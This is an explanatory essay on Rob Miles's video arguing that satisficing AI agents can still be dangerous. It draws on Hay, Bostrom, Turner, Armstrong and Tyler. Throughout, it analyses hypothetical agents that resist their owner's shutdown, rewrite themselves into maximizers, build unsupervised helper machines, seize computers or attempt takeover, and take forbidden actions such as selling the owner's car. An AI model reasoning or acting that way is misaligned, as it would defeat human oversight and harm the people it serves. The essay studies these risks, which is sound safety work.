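# Rob Miles's "AI That Doesn't Try Too Hard": the argument that satisficing AI may still be dangerous

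## The video and the stamp-collecting machine

*AI That Doesn't Try Too Hard* is a 2019 YouTube video by Robert Miles, a science communicator who specialises in AI safety. The usual worry about a very capable AI is that it might pursue its goal as far as possible, regardless of the harm to everyone else. The video examines a solution that occurs to many people when they first hear this, which is to build an AI that stops at "enough". Miles argues that the obvious ways of doing this fail, because a machine with a capped goal can still have reason to take extreme measures, and a machine that accepts any good-enough plan may accept a catastrophic one. His example is an imaginary machine that collects stamps.

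Talks.cam's *Engineering Safe AI*, a notice for a Cambridge talk by Miles, describes AI safety research as a small but growing field in which researchers try to foresee problems AI might pose and find remedies. It says Miles is known for his appearances on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and for his own channel. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), he explained that he lives on Patreon subscriptions and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, so he can ignore YouTube's incentives to upload often. He works slowly because he wants each video to be the best available on its subject. He also helps research groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain their work to outsiders. The host, Spencer Greenberg, was astonished that some of the technical videos had close to a million views, though he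 did not say which ones.

### Where the stamp collector comes from

The machine is older than Miles's channel. Nick Hay, a computer scientist who had written a thesis called *Optimal Agents* at the University of Auckland, described it in 2007 in a short piece called "The Stamp Collecting Device". A profile page, Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*, quotes the piece at length. In Hay's story a stamp collector with an interest in AI builds a device that will run for one year. It exchanges packets with the internet (a packet is the small unit of data that computers send one another), and it works as follows:

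1. The device holds a model of the universe. The model gives the probability of each state the world might be in, predicts which packets will arrive, and simulates the effect of any packets the device might send.
2. For every possible sequence of outgoing packets, the model works forward to the final state of the world and counts the stamps the device has collected.
3. The device sends the sequence with the highest count.

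Nobody could build this device. A single packet of ordinary size carries up to 1,500 bytes, so its contents can vary in about 2^12,000 ways, a number with more than 3,600 digits, and the device has to consider every combination of a year's worth of packets. Hay skips the problem with a joke about the margin being too small for the details. The impossibility doesn't matter much for his purpose, because the exhaustive search is there to make sure that no option is left out. The options include packets that make up a polite bid in an online auction and packets that make up a computer virus, and the device sends the virus if doing so leads to more stamps.

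Hay expected readers to object that infecting the internet to collect stamps seems stupid, so the device would realise that its owner had something else in mind, or would wonder whether there was a better goal. He also expected them to ask, "Isn't it satisfied with 170,000 stamps?" Hay replies that we don't need to guess, because we have the complete design, and it contains no step at which the device asks itself anything. It picks the output with the most stamps. Hay warns against understanding the device by analogy to humans, and he ends the story with a world full of stamps.

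I think that "we have the complete design" is the useful part of the reply, and it cuts both ways.

For the stamp-collecting machine, 170,000 stamps are not enough because its last step calls for the highest count. In his 2019 video, Miles discusses what happens if an engineer changes that step.

Miles had used the example before. The television database entry TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020) lists an eight-minute Computerphile video of 17 June 2015 in which he uses "the deadly stamp collector" to warn against assuming that a general AI would think like a person. Hay draws the same moral. By February 2017, according to TheTVDB's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2020), Miles had left the "Killer Stamp Collector" behind for a more concrete case. His return to it in 2019 makes sense because the agent consists only of a world model, a count of stamps and a decision rule,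 which makes it easier to see what changing the decision rule does.

### Utility, expected utility and maximizers

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. Its utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. For Hay's device, that number is the count of stamps at the end of the year.

Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so the agent also needs a way to score a gamble. The standard one is expected utility: take each outcome an action might have, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up the results. The philosopher Michael Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, gives the formula, which for an action A with possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on comes to

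EU(A) = P(O₁ given A) × U(O₁) + P(O₂ given A) × U(O₂) + …

A maximizer is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility. Suppose a small stamp collector has found only three plans, each of which either works or yields nothing.

| Plan | Chance it works | Stamps if it works | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from a dealer | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| Bid in an auction | 30% | 200 | 60 |
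| Sell the owner's car, without asking, and buy stamps | 95% | 5,000 | 4,750 |

With only the first two plans available, the maximizer bids in the auction, even though the bid fails seven times out of ten, because it chooses the plan with the highest average number of stamps. Reliability matters only so far as it raises that average. If the third plan is added, the maximizer chooses it, and the owner loses the car. The utility function counts only stamps, so losing the car doesn't lower the score, and even a slight gain in stamps would have been enough to change the choice.

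The same thing happens with anything else the function leaves out. GreaterWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* describes the best-known version of the thought experiment, in which an extremely powerful optimizer makes paperclips instead of collecting stamps. It destroys humanity as a side effect, by consuming resources that people need to survive, and this could happen even if its designers were competent and meant no harm. According to the entry, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the subject carries little emotional weight. Stamps work just as well. A harmless-sounding goal makes the point clearer because the danger can't come from anything sinister in the goal itself.

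In the 2021 interview, Miles used AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, to explain why the owner might not be able to simply unplug the machine. AlphaGo plays far better than any human, but it acts only on the board, so its makers can switch it off if they dislike what it does. A general system acts in the same world as its makers, so it can foresee being switched off or given a new goal and plan around that, much as AlphaGo plans around an opponent's move. Hay's device would do this without any instinct for self-preservation. If the owner unplugs it in March, there will be fewer stamps in December, so a sequence of packets that leads to the unplugging gets a lower count than one that prevents it.

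This argument is deduced from a design, so it isn't direct evidence of how any existing AI system behaves. A real system might have a poor model of the world, consider only a handful of plans, or have no single quantity that it maximizes. But the deduction does establish that an agent can be skilled at reaching a goal without having good sense about side effects. Somebody has to build that sense into the goal or into the way the agent chooses.

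### Satisficing before AI safety

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough, and the idea was used to describe people long before it was applied to dangerous machines. Herbert Simon, an American scholar of economics, psychology and computer science who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, coined the term in the 1950s from "satisfy" and "suffice". To maximize expected utility, a person would have to rate every possible outcome of every available action on one numerical scale and weight each rating by its probability. Simon held that nobody has the mental capacity to do this in a typical choice.

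As Byron explains it, Simon simplified the task in two ways. He replaced the numerical scale with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Then he removed the probabilities, so a person should choose an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. This rule is so strict that if 50 stamps count as satisfactory, none of the three plans in the table qualifies, because each might end with no stamps.

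People can also use Simon's rule to decide when to stop searching. Someone choosing a wine for dinner can stop at the first bottle that will do, without comparing every bottle in the shop.

The satisficer in Miles's video keeps Simon's stopping rule but drops most of the rest of his procedure. It calculates an expected utility for each plan it considers, using the full numerical scale and all the probabilities, and accepts the first plan that reaches a set threshold. So it does the calculation Simon wanted to spare people, and it lacks his guarantee that every possible outcome will be acceptable. It is fine to call this satisficing, but any reassurance the word carries from everyday life applies to a rather different procedure.

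Hay's device would also satisfice for a different reason than people do. People settle for good enough because searching takes time and effort they would rather spend elsewhere. Defenders of maximizing can argue that someone who stops when further searching isn't worth the effort may be maximizing within the limits of time, money and brainpower. Hay's device has no such limits. It has already evaluated every sequence, so a threshold would save no effort, and the designers would add one only in the hope of making the device safer.

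Philosophers had already asked what reason a person could have for choosing a good-enough option over a better one. Michael Slote argued that a rational person may choose an option she judges inferior, as long as it is good enough. Byron uses two bottles of wine to explain why others find this puzzling. Someone has a Zinfandel and a Shiraz and, all things considered, prefers the Zinfandel. The Shiraz is satisfactory, but it is unclear what reason she could have for opening it. One reply treats rationality as a set of duties that a choice can meet or exceed. On this view, choosing the Shiraz may be permissible, but she still has no reason to choose it over the Zinfandel.

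An objection by the philosopher David Schmidtz bears even more closely on the hope for safe machines. Some writers had linked satisficing with the virtue of moderation, on the grounds that misers and gluttons are maximizers. Schmidtz replied, in Byron's summary, that nothing in the idea of satisficing makes the satisfactory amount a moderate one. A person might regard three dozen cookies as a satisfactory serving, while a maximizer might end up with a modest amount if getting more wasn't worth it. Stopping at "enough" doesn't by itself limit how much a chooser gets or what it does to get it.

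### The video's place in the field

The influence of a video like this is hard to measure. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Miles suggested that people tend to cite the highest-status version of an idea that they can get away with, so someone who learned an argument from YouTube will mention the book or paper instead. He admitted to doing this himself. If he is right, counting citations would understate the reach of his videos.

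Miles told Greenberg about Stampy, a bot on his Discord server named after the stamp collector in the old Computerphile example. Stampy gathered questions from the comments under Miles's videos and posted them on the server, where members drafted answers. Other members put stamps on the drafts they liked, and once a draft had enough, the bot posted it to YouTube as a reply. A member's stamps counted for more if that member's own answers had earned many stamps, and the scoring was anchored to Miles's own judgment.

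The project grew into *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, a website with interactive questions and answers about existential risk from AI. It had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft when *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* announced its trial opening. *Keep Stampy Alive*, the site's undated funding appeal, reported that the team had halved its monthly spending to about $6,000 and was down to a skeleton crew.

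LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI safety took place, also links to the video in its two-sentence entry on satisficers. The entry defines a satisficer as something that aims for a set level of utility rather than maximizing it. It presents satisficing as a candidate solution to the "Other-izer problem", the forum's name for the search for a workable alternative to maximizing. The entry does not discuss the dangers itself, but a note with the link says the video explains "why satisficers are still dangerous".

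## Miles's argument: why a limited goal can still lead to extreme actions

Miles makes a series of changes to the stamp collector, each meant to stop it from going too far. He starts with its utility function and later changes its decision rule.

### A cap at 100 stamps

The simplest change is to cap the utility function so that it stops rising at a set level. With a cap of 100, the utility of an outcome is the number of stamps or 100, whichever is smaller, so a planet covered in stamps is worth no more than a hundred stamps.

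Suppose for now that the machine can predict exactly how every plan will turn out. The uncapped collector had an incentive to wreck the world because doing so would get it more stamps. The cap removes that incentive, since buying 100 stamps from a dealer now earns the maximum score.

But the dealer option only ties for the top score. Selling the owner's car and buying 5,000 stamps also scores 100, and so does a virus that makes every printer on the internet print stamps. Miles made the same point about a bank account in the Clearer Thinking interview. When Greenberg suggested telling an AI to get at least a million dollars and not to care about anything beyond that, Miles answered that the best policy is then undefined, because there are endless ways to reach a million, which still include hacking the bank, stealing the money and taking out a giant loan.

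When several plans tie at 100, some detail of the code determines which one the program picks. The search will end with the first of them if it replaces its current best plan only with a strictly better one, and with the last if it also replaces it with an equal one. The engineer who wrote that line may never have thought about the difference. A program that is indifferent between safe and catastrophic plans is better than one that prefers the catastrophic ones, but it is still not safe enough to rely on.

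### The same cap when plans can fail

So far, we have assumed that the machine knows how every plan will turn out. Without that assumption, there might be two buttons, one that gives 50 or 150 stamps with equal probability and another that gives 80 or 90. The table shows what they are worth with and without the cap, along with the three plans the small stamp collector considered earlier.

| Plan | Expected utility, no cap | Expected utility, cap at 100 |
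|---|---|---|
| Button giving 50 or 150 stamps | 100 | 75 |
| Button giving 80 or 90 stamps | 85 | 85 |
| Order from a dealer (90% chance of 60) | 54 | 54 |
| Bid in an auction (30% chance of 200) | 60 | 30 |
| Sell the owner's car (95% chance of 5,000) | 4,750 | 95 |

The uncapped agent presses the button that gives 50 or 150 stamps, while the capped agent presses the other one, because 50 stamps too many no longer make up for 50 too few. The capped agent also prefers the dealer to the auction. So the cap does make the agent more cautious, in that it stops gambling on large wins.

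But the capped agent still sells the car. Although the cap removes nearly all of that plan's earlier advantage, selling the car is the most reliable way to get 100 stamps. A capped agent chooses the plan most likely to reach the cap, and that plan can be a drastic one.

The problem remains even if we take the car away. Suppose the agent can order 100 stamps at a time, and each order has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. After n orders, the capped expected utility is 100 × (1 − 0.01ⁿ).

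| Orders placed | Chance that at least one arrives | Expected utility, cap at 100 | Expected utility, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 99.99 | 198 |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9999 | 297 |

Each further order closes 99% of the remaining gap, so the gap never closes completely. The third order adds less than a hundredth of a stamp to the expected total. A person would stop long before that to save money and effort, but the agent counts only stamps, so it orders again. Miles told Greenberg that "there's no cap on the available certainty". The agent has become a maximizer again, and it now maximizes the probability of having at least 100 stamps.

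Ordering too many stamps is a fairly mild result. But a single event could stop every order, such as a postal strike, the bank freezing the account, or the owner shutting the agent down. Once these shared risks make up most of the remaining chance of failure, a fiftieth order barely helps, and the agent gains more by dealing with the strike, the bank or the owner.

Miles said the agent might far overshoot its goal, since a plan that is sure to bring in between a billion and a trillion dollars is also very sure to bring in a million. He said it might also keep trying to reduce its uncertainty by building redundant machinery to check the balance again and again. Greenberg added that this seems unnatural until one imagines truly caring about a single thing and checking it just as often.

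Miles conceded that examples like these always end up in "wacky sci-fi territory", and that nothing in the real world is a perfect utility maximizer. But he argued that engineers use the ideal maximizer as a target, so if the ideal behaves terribly, real systems become more of a problem the closer they get to it. That seems right, but it leaves open how close a system has to get before the trouble starts.

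### Exactly 100 stamps

Since overshooting is part of the problem, the next idea is to give the agent utility only for having exactly 100 stamps. A collection of 99 or 101 is then worth nothing. Placing three orders becomes a bad plan, because all three will probably arrive.

Now suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the pile on the desk doesn't contain exactly 100 stamps. If it counts the pile, it has a 99% chance of catching any mistake, and it can then add or remove stamps to correct it. One count raises the chance of success from 99% to 99.99%, and another raises it to 99.9999%, the same figures as with repeated orders.

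Counting the stamps again raises expected utility only because the agent would correct the pile if it found the wrong number. A capable agent can nearly always do this, so it nearly always has a reason to count again. But repeated counts, like repeated orders, can all fail for the same reason. Two stamps might be stuck together, the camera might be faulty, or somebody might steal a stamp in the night. The agent would then have reason to get a better camera, and after that perhaps a guarded building.

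### Bostrom's paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), five years before the video. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on "malignant failure modes", describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by trying to become more certain of the count than by stopping. Bostrom calls the wider problem infrastructure profusion, in which an AI puts most of the available resources into infrastructure that serves its goal, at people's expense.

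In the book he also discusses an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips. He points out that it might never entirely rule out having hallucinated the paperclips or having false memories of making them. If so, carrying on and building more infrastructure would quite possibly always have a higher expected utility than halting. This doubt is harder to resolve than doubt about a faulty camera, because the agent can't settle it just by buying a new camera.

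When a finite goal is hard to reach even once, the agent has reason to gather resources from the start. Alexander Turner retells an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An AI has to prove a mathematical conjecture. It needs only one proof, but it turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to maximize its chance of success. The AI may correctly predict that people would object, but their objections don't affect the quantity it maximizes.

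### When a capped agent would leave the world alone

One LessWrong reader accepted Miles's point about capped goals but asked whether a capped agent isn't at least somewhat less dangerous in practice. If taking over the world would yield a trillion stamps, an uncapped agent would try it even at a 1% chance of success, because the attempt is worth ten billion stamps on average. For a capped agent, a takeover plan that is 99.9% likely to work is worth at most 99.9 stamps, while three ordinary orders are worth 99.9999, so the agent places the orders instead of attempting a takeover.

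This is a good objection, and Miles's argument needs a qualification to meet it. Under the cap, the agent always has a reason to do more, but the extra step need not be extreme. An extreme step has to make reaching the goal more certain, and trying to conquer the world is risky.

This protection depends on the comparison's assumption that the agent must choose between the orders and the takeover, or that it would lose the stamps it already has if the takeover failed. The reader had something like the second case in mind, suggesting that people might commit in advance to destroying whatever the machine values. If a failed attempt did the stamps no harm, the agent could place its three orders and also attempt the takeover. It would then end up without stamps only if both failed, a one-in-a-billion chance, so doing both beats placing the orders alone.

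The protection also disappears if ordinary methods are less reliable than the takeover. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that the owner will switch the machine off and cancel everything. The agent then can't get above 99.8 however many orders it places, so the takeover, at 99.9, becomes the better plan. This case is rather worrying because the remaining risk comes from human control, which a takeover removes.

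As the reader noted, greater intelligence could make a takeover more or less likely. A smarter agent might find a takeover plan that is better than 99.9999% reliable, but it might also become more confident that it already has its stamps. The argument doesn't establish which effect would be larger. Even where the objection holds, it applies only to plans that put the stamps at risk, and quietly taking over some idle computers to monitor the collection might carry very little risk.

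### The satisficer

The same reader asked what would happen if the designers capped expected utility instead of utility. This amounts to the video's satisficer, which takes the first plan that reaches its threshold.

Suppose utility is again the number of stamps, and the satisficer accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 100. (If utility were capped at 100, the threshold would have to be lower, because no uncertain plan could reach an expected utility of 100.) A single order for 102 stamps with a 99% chance of arriving has an expected utility of 100.98, so the satisficer places the order and stops searching. It has no reason to order again or recount the stamps, which is an improvement on the capped maximizer.

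However, a threshold sets only a minimum, so turning the world into stamps also passes. Of the small collector's three earlier plans, only selling the car passes, because the dealer scores 54 and the auction 60. An owner who set the threshold at 100 stamps, thinking it modest, would have ruled out the two harmless plans. If the owner lowers the threshold to 50, all three pass, and the agent takes whichever one it considers first.

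So a lot depends on the order of the search. People tend to think of ordinary plans first, because those are the ones they remember. A program doesn't do this unless someone designs it to. If Hay's device went through its packet sequences from shortest to longest, it might well find a compact virus before it found a year of letters to dealers. The search could also turn up a plan for the agent to rewrite itself as a maximizer, and that plan might also meet the goal. Miles concludes that a satisficer has no particular reason either to choose a catastrophe or to avoid one.

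### How often would a satisficer seek control?

If the agent searches in random order, the first plan it finds that meets the threshold is a random draw from all the plans that do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among the options that reach the threshold. They then ask how often it would choose options that require power, by which they mean the ability to reach many different outcomes.

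Their example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and immediately be killed by a ghost, or go right and finish the game with either a cherry or an apple. They assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in all six possible arrangements, and set the satisficer's threshold at 3. In two arrangements death is worth 0, so the satisficer always goes for a fruit. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both meet the threshold, and the satisficer picks each half of the time. Averaged over the six arrangements, it stays alive two thirds of the time, although nobody gave it a preference for staying alive.

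The same reasoning works for four outcomes, only one of which the satisficer can reach without wide control over the world. If their utilities are 100, 60, 20 and 0 and the threshold is 50, two outcomes always pass. The utilities can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. In 12 of them, the outcome that needs no control falls below the threshold, so the satisficer is certain to choose one that needs it. In the other 12, it passes alongside one of the others, so the satisficer chooses the one that needs control half the time. The average is (12 × 1 + 12 × ½) / 24, or three quarters. Any threshold that at least one outcome passes gives the same result, because each outcome is equally likely to be chosen over all the arrangements.

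The general theorem counts the ways to rearrange a utility function's values among the outcomes, instead of averaging. It applies when one set of options contains n copies of a smaller set, which means roughly that relabelling the outcomes can turn the smaller set into n separate parts of the larger one without changing the options overall. In that case, for any utility function, the rearrangements that make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller set by at least n to 1.

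Turner and Tadepalli prove this for satisficers, maximizers, and even agents that minimize utility. It holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. The result relies on what they call retargetability, which means that changing the utilities can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. An agent that always made the same choice, whatever the utilities, would not be retargetable. Turner concludes that trying too hard is only part of the danger, since most of what a capable agent could bring about requires it to gain power first.

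The theorem concerns agents that select an outcome and then competently steer towards it. It doesn't imply that random behaviour leads to power, since a Pac-Man that moves at random soon gets eaten. The paper compares the distinction to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning a steering wheel at random.

For the stamp collector, the theorem's weakest assumption is the averaging over utility functions. An engineer chooses one function, perhaps after a good deal of thought, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that this particular function leads to a search for power. Among plans that yield enough stamps, the relevant figure is the share that need wide control, which depends on the machine's abilities and on how one divides the possibilities into separate plans. If the four outcomes all yield at least 100 stamps, the random satisficer chooses control three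 quarters of the time, but listing ten dealers as ten separate outcomes would make that figure much lower. The theorem therefore gives a reason not to presume that a satisficer is safe, but it doesn't predict how often one would seek control.

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their result for satisficers covers only a finite set of options, and they did not see how to apply their more general theorem to settings with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. They also say that their results do not prove that people will build AI agents that seek power over the world. In 2022 they thought that training agents was not yet dangerous because the agents could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers, but this reason becomes weaker as agents become more capable.

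Turner has since had reservations about how people might use the work. He came to think that reward in training does not necessarily become what a trained system pursues, and that his earlier theorems about optimal agents had relied too heavily on assuming that it does. He made the same criticism of the 2022 paper, though less strongly. When he shared it with other alignment researchers, he wrote that the usual worries about utility maximization were subtly misguided and that he had feared the paper would make matters worse. He still considered it informative about agents that make choices based on how many diamonds or paperclips will result. The stamp collector is such an agent, but it is much less clear that a trained AI system would be one.

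In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the wider use of such results. He challenges how leading arguments for AI risk use the claim that power is useful for many different goals. These arguments conclude that AI systems will seek power and that designers will struggle to find useful goals for which it has no value. For a satisficer, the conclusion that it will seek power does not follow from this claim alone, because a plan can be useful for many goals without being the first one a given agent finds.

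## Whether a satisficer would turn itself into a maximizer, or build one

In the last step of his video, Miles considers that a satisficer might come across a plan to change its own code so that it maximizes. For the stamp collector, this could be a tiny edit, replacing the instruction to return the first plan that scores at least 100 with one to return the plan with the highest score.

Suppose the owner wants 100 copies of a stamp that no dealer has stocked for decades. An ordinary plan would involve finding the collectors who own one, raising the money and persuading each of them to sell, which might take thousands of steps. The edit that turns the satisficer into a maximizer is still one line long. The satisficer can score this edit without knowing what it would do afterward, just as someone can expect a strong chess program to win without predicting its moves. If a maximizer with the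 same abilities would probably get well over 100 of the stamps, the edit passes the threshold, and a search that tries short plans first will reach it long before the ordinary plan.

If common stamps are enough, ordering them from a dealer is a short plan too, and the search may well find it first. So this step of the argument is most convincing for hard tasks, which are also the tasks people would most want a very capable AI to do. It assumes that the agent can edit its own code and that its search covers such edits.

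### Armstrong's inequality

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made much the same argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), eight years before the video. He first illustrates the appeal of a satisficer with an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is 9. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it stops.

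Armstrong then compares a world that contains a maximizer with one that contains an otherwise equivalent satisficer:

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

Expected utility is at least as high with the maximizer as with the satisficer, because the maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong allows one exception, for cases where other agents penalise an agent specifically for being a maximizer.

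If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, becoming a maximizer will reach the threshold too, because the maximizer could carry out that strategy or a better one. If the strategy is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach the threshold.

One commenter doubted the inequality, since a cautious satisficer might turn down lottery tickets that a maximizer would buy. Armstrong replied that this caution is what makes the satisficer worse at getting expected utility. He is right about that, but the comparison ignores the time spent searching. A maximizer that has to examine every plan first might never act. The inequality holds only if the new agent takes its own search time into account.

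Armstrong concluded that, without very well-programmed rules against this, we should assume satisficers are "as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers". The inequality doesn't support a claim that strong, because it shows only that the rewrite passes the test whenever the satisficer's own strategy does, not how likely the agent is to pick the rewrite.

### Sally on the game show

The commenter BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has a positive reason to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally the Satisficer has a threshold of 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

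| Coin toss | Sally stays a satisficer | Sally becomes a maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Loses | 8 | 8 |
| Wins | 9 (accepts the first offer) | 10 (turns down the first offer) |
| Expected utility before the toss | 8.5 | 9 |

As a satisficer, Sally can't refuse 9 paperclips, because 9 is good enough. She knows this before the toss, so she expects only 8.5 if she remains a satisficer. Becoming a maximizer would raise that expectation to 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

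Another commenter objected that Sally could regard the whole game as worth 9 and leave her code alone. This works if she can decide before the toss to refuse the first offer and stick to that decision. Armstrong thought a satisficer that commits to complete strategies in this way (he calls it "timeless") would already behave as a maximizer. He added that if it wasn't sure it could work out all the right strategies in advance, it might still rewrite itself as a precaution.

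But the planning satisficer matches the maximizer here only because the best possible score happens to equal the threshold. Suppose the second prize is 12 paperclips instead of 10. The maximizer's expected utility is now 10, but Sally can reach 9 by refusing the first offer one time in three. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer that plans ahead can still choose among all the strategies above its threshold.

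Sally could also make a smaller change to herself in the original game. If she raises her threshold to 10 after winning the toss, she refuses the 9 paperclips and gets the same result as a maximizer. So the example shows that a satisficer can have a reason to change its decision rule, but the new rule needn't be to maximize. Maximizing has the advantage of working even if she doesn't know the prizes in advance.

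### Building a maximizer instead

Preventing the agent from changing its own code doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could build a separate maximizer. Hay's device can only send packets, but those packets might install a copy of the device with a different decision rule on somebody else's computer.

One LessWrong reader who had watched the video found this puzzling, because it wouldn't help a man who wants a fairly nice girlfriend to create a copy of himself that wants the best possible girlfriend. The cases differ because the man wants a girlfriend for himself, while a utility function that counts the stamps in the owner's album gives the same score no matter who put them there.

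Tim Tyler raised the problem two years before Armstrong's post, in his essay *Stopping Superintelligence* (2009). He asked how to build a very capable machine that switches itself off on request, at a set time or when it finishes a task. One difficulty is deciding what counts as the machine. It may have built other machines or hired people to do parts of the job, and if its owner switches it off, "an army of its minions and hired help" may still be working on the original task. The machine has good reason to recruit them, since they add to its power and make it harder to stop.

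Commenting on Armstrong's post, Tyler said the real problem with satisficers is that building a maximizing helper to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to reach a threshold. The helper may then carry on unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied and stops. Another commenter added that even a helper that isn't a maximizer would be dangerous enough if it made paperclips and copies of itself.

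Tyler was fairly optimistic about solving this. He proposed that before shutting down, the machine should enter a quiet state in which it gets utility only if it has stopped its earlier activities, which would give it a reason to call off its contractors. He also wanted it to treat any machines it had built as parts of its own body and switch them off too, and he wanted its owners to stop it regularly for inspection. He expected owners to be reluctant to stop it because it would be so useful.

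These precautions might work, but they require far more from the designer than setting a threshold does. Tyler also found a dilemma in them. If the machine's goals cover what happens after it shuts down, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage the future. If its goals cover nothing after, say, 2100, it has no reason to prevent its waste from causing harm after that date.

### Why a satisficer might stay as it is

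Several readers of Armstrong's 2011 post asked why a satisficer would change anything if its expected utility was already above the threshold. It wouldn't, but an agent in that position has nothing left to do. The stamp collector has no stamps when it is first switched on, and doing nothing would give it an expected utility of about zero. Becoming a maximizer at that point would meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not.

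But if the agent is confident that its ordinary search will soon find a plan worth 100 stamps, continuing the search also meets its threshold. The objection is therefore strongest for easy tasks, where the video's argument is also weakest.

One might try to keep the agent steady by requiring that its expected utility never drop below the threshold once it gets there. In the same discussion, someone pointed out in reply that the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off on reaching the threshold, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

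Another objection turns on where the cap goes. Let X be the number of paperclips. Armstrong's satisficer in effect scores a plan by min(E[X], 9), which caps the average. The commenter who raised this thought it more natural to use E[min(X, 9)], which caps each outcome before averaging. The two rules differ sharply on a plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips:

| Plan | E[X] | min(E[X], 9) | E[min(X, 9)] |
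|---|---|---|---|
| Build 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Take the gamble | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

If the cap applies to the average, the agent values the absurd gamble as much as nine actual paperclips, but if the cap applies to each outcome, the gamble is almost worthless to it. An ordinary paperclip maximizer would take the gamble, so an agent with capped outcomes would not choose to be replaced by one.

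Armstrong answered that an agent with capped outcomes is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. It therefore has the same problem as the capped stamp collector. He thought the remaining disagreement was over the word "satisficer", and his critic agreed. The choice between the two rules still matters to an engineer, because the agents fail in different ways.

The same critic complained that Armstrong had put the satisfaction outside the utility function, where the agent would treat it as a nuisance. He compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes. A comment on the LessWrong question *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer?* lists three exceptions to the claim that an AI would do better by becoming a maximizer: the AI has a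 goal of not being one, it has a goal of not modifying itself, or it expects other powerful agents to treat it better if it isn't one. A goal of not modifying itself wouldn't stop the agent from building a separate maximizer.

Giving a satisficer several targets may not make it safer, even though maximizing one quantity could ruin the others. Suppose the agent has to collect 100 stamps and also leave £1,000 in the owner's account. Armstrong replied that a designer can combine such targets into a single score by measuring how far each quantity is above its target and taking the smaller margin. A maximizer of that score would also protect the owner's money, but it would still ignore anything nobody had listed. Miles said in the Clearer Thinking interview that a system that protects the twenty things you care about most can still sacrifice the twenty-first.

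The most obvious shortcut seems to be for the agent to set its own score to the largest number the computer can store. One LessWrong reader suggested that this would be simpler than becoming a maximizer and would score higher. It would score higher if the agent evaluates plans by predicting the number in its score register, though the owner would get no stamps. But if the agent uses its current utility function to count the stamps in the predicted future, the shortcut scores zero and fails the test.

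Miles described the second kind of agent to Greenberg by imagining a pill that would make a parent perfectly happy for life if they killed their children. No parent would take it, because they judge the offer by the values they have now. The same reasoning doesn't protect a satisficer's decision rule. A stamp satisficer that becomes a stamp maximizer keeps the same utility function, so the change looks fine when judged by the number of stamps.

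### Armstrong's later views

The word "want" in the title of Armstrong's 2011 post was too strong for most cases. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), he traced the issue to the difference between > and ≥. A maximizer chooses plan p over plan q if p has the higher expected utility. A satisficer only marks each plan as a pass or a fail, so p's mark is never worse than q's but may be the same. The satisficer is therefore always allowed to choose the maximizer's plan, but it has to only when no other plan passes.

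By 2015 Armstrong had shifted his emphasis to the number of things a satisficer is allowed to do. He described an agent that needs to make one paperclip and can do it by pressing a button. It could just press the button, but it could also turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything, or convert the universe into cream cheese first, as long as the button still got pressed. The definition of a satisficer doesn't limit it to doing the minimum necessary, although people imagine that is what it will do.

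*Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) attempts to list what people have in mind when they imagine a safe satisficer. Its presence should make little difference to agents with other goals, and it should neither effectively help a maximizer of its own utility function nor effectively resist a minimizer of it. The condition against helping a maximizer would stop the satisficer from turning itself into a maximizer or building one, if anyone could turn that condition into code.

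A commenter on that post offered a more traditional definition of a satisficer, with a utility function, a threshold and a fixed order in which the agent considers its options. A "well-behaved" satisficer considers them roughly from least to most effort and harm to others. To adjust the light in a room, it would consider the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. This would deal with Miles's short plan only if the ordering takes proper account of harm. Changing one line of code takes hardly any effort, so an ordering based on effort alone would put it near the front.

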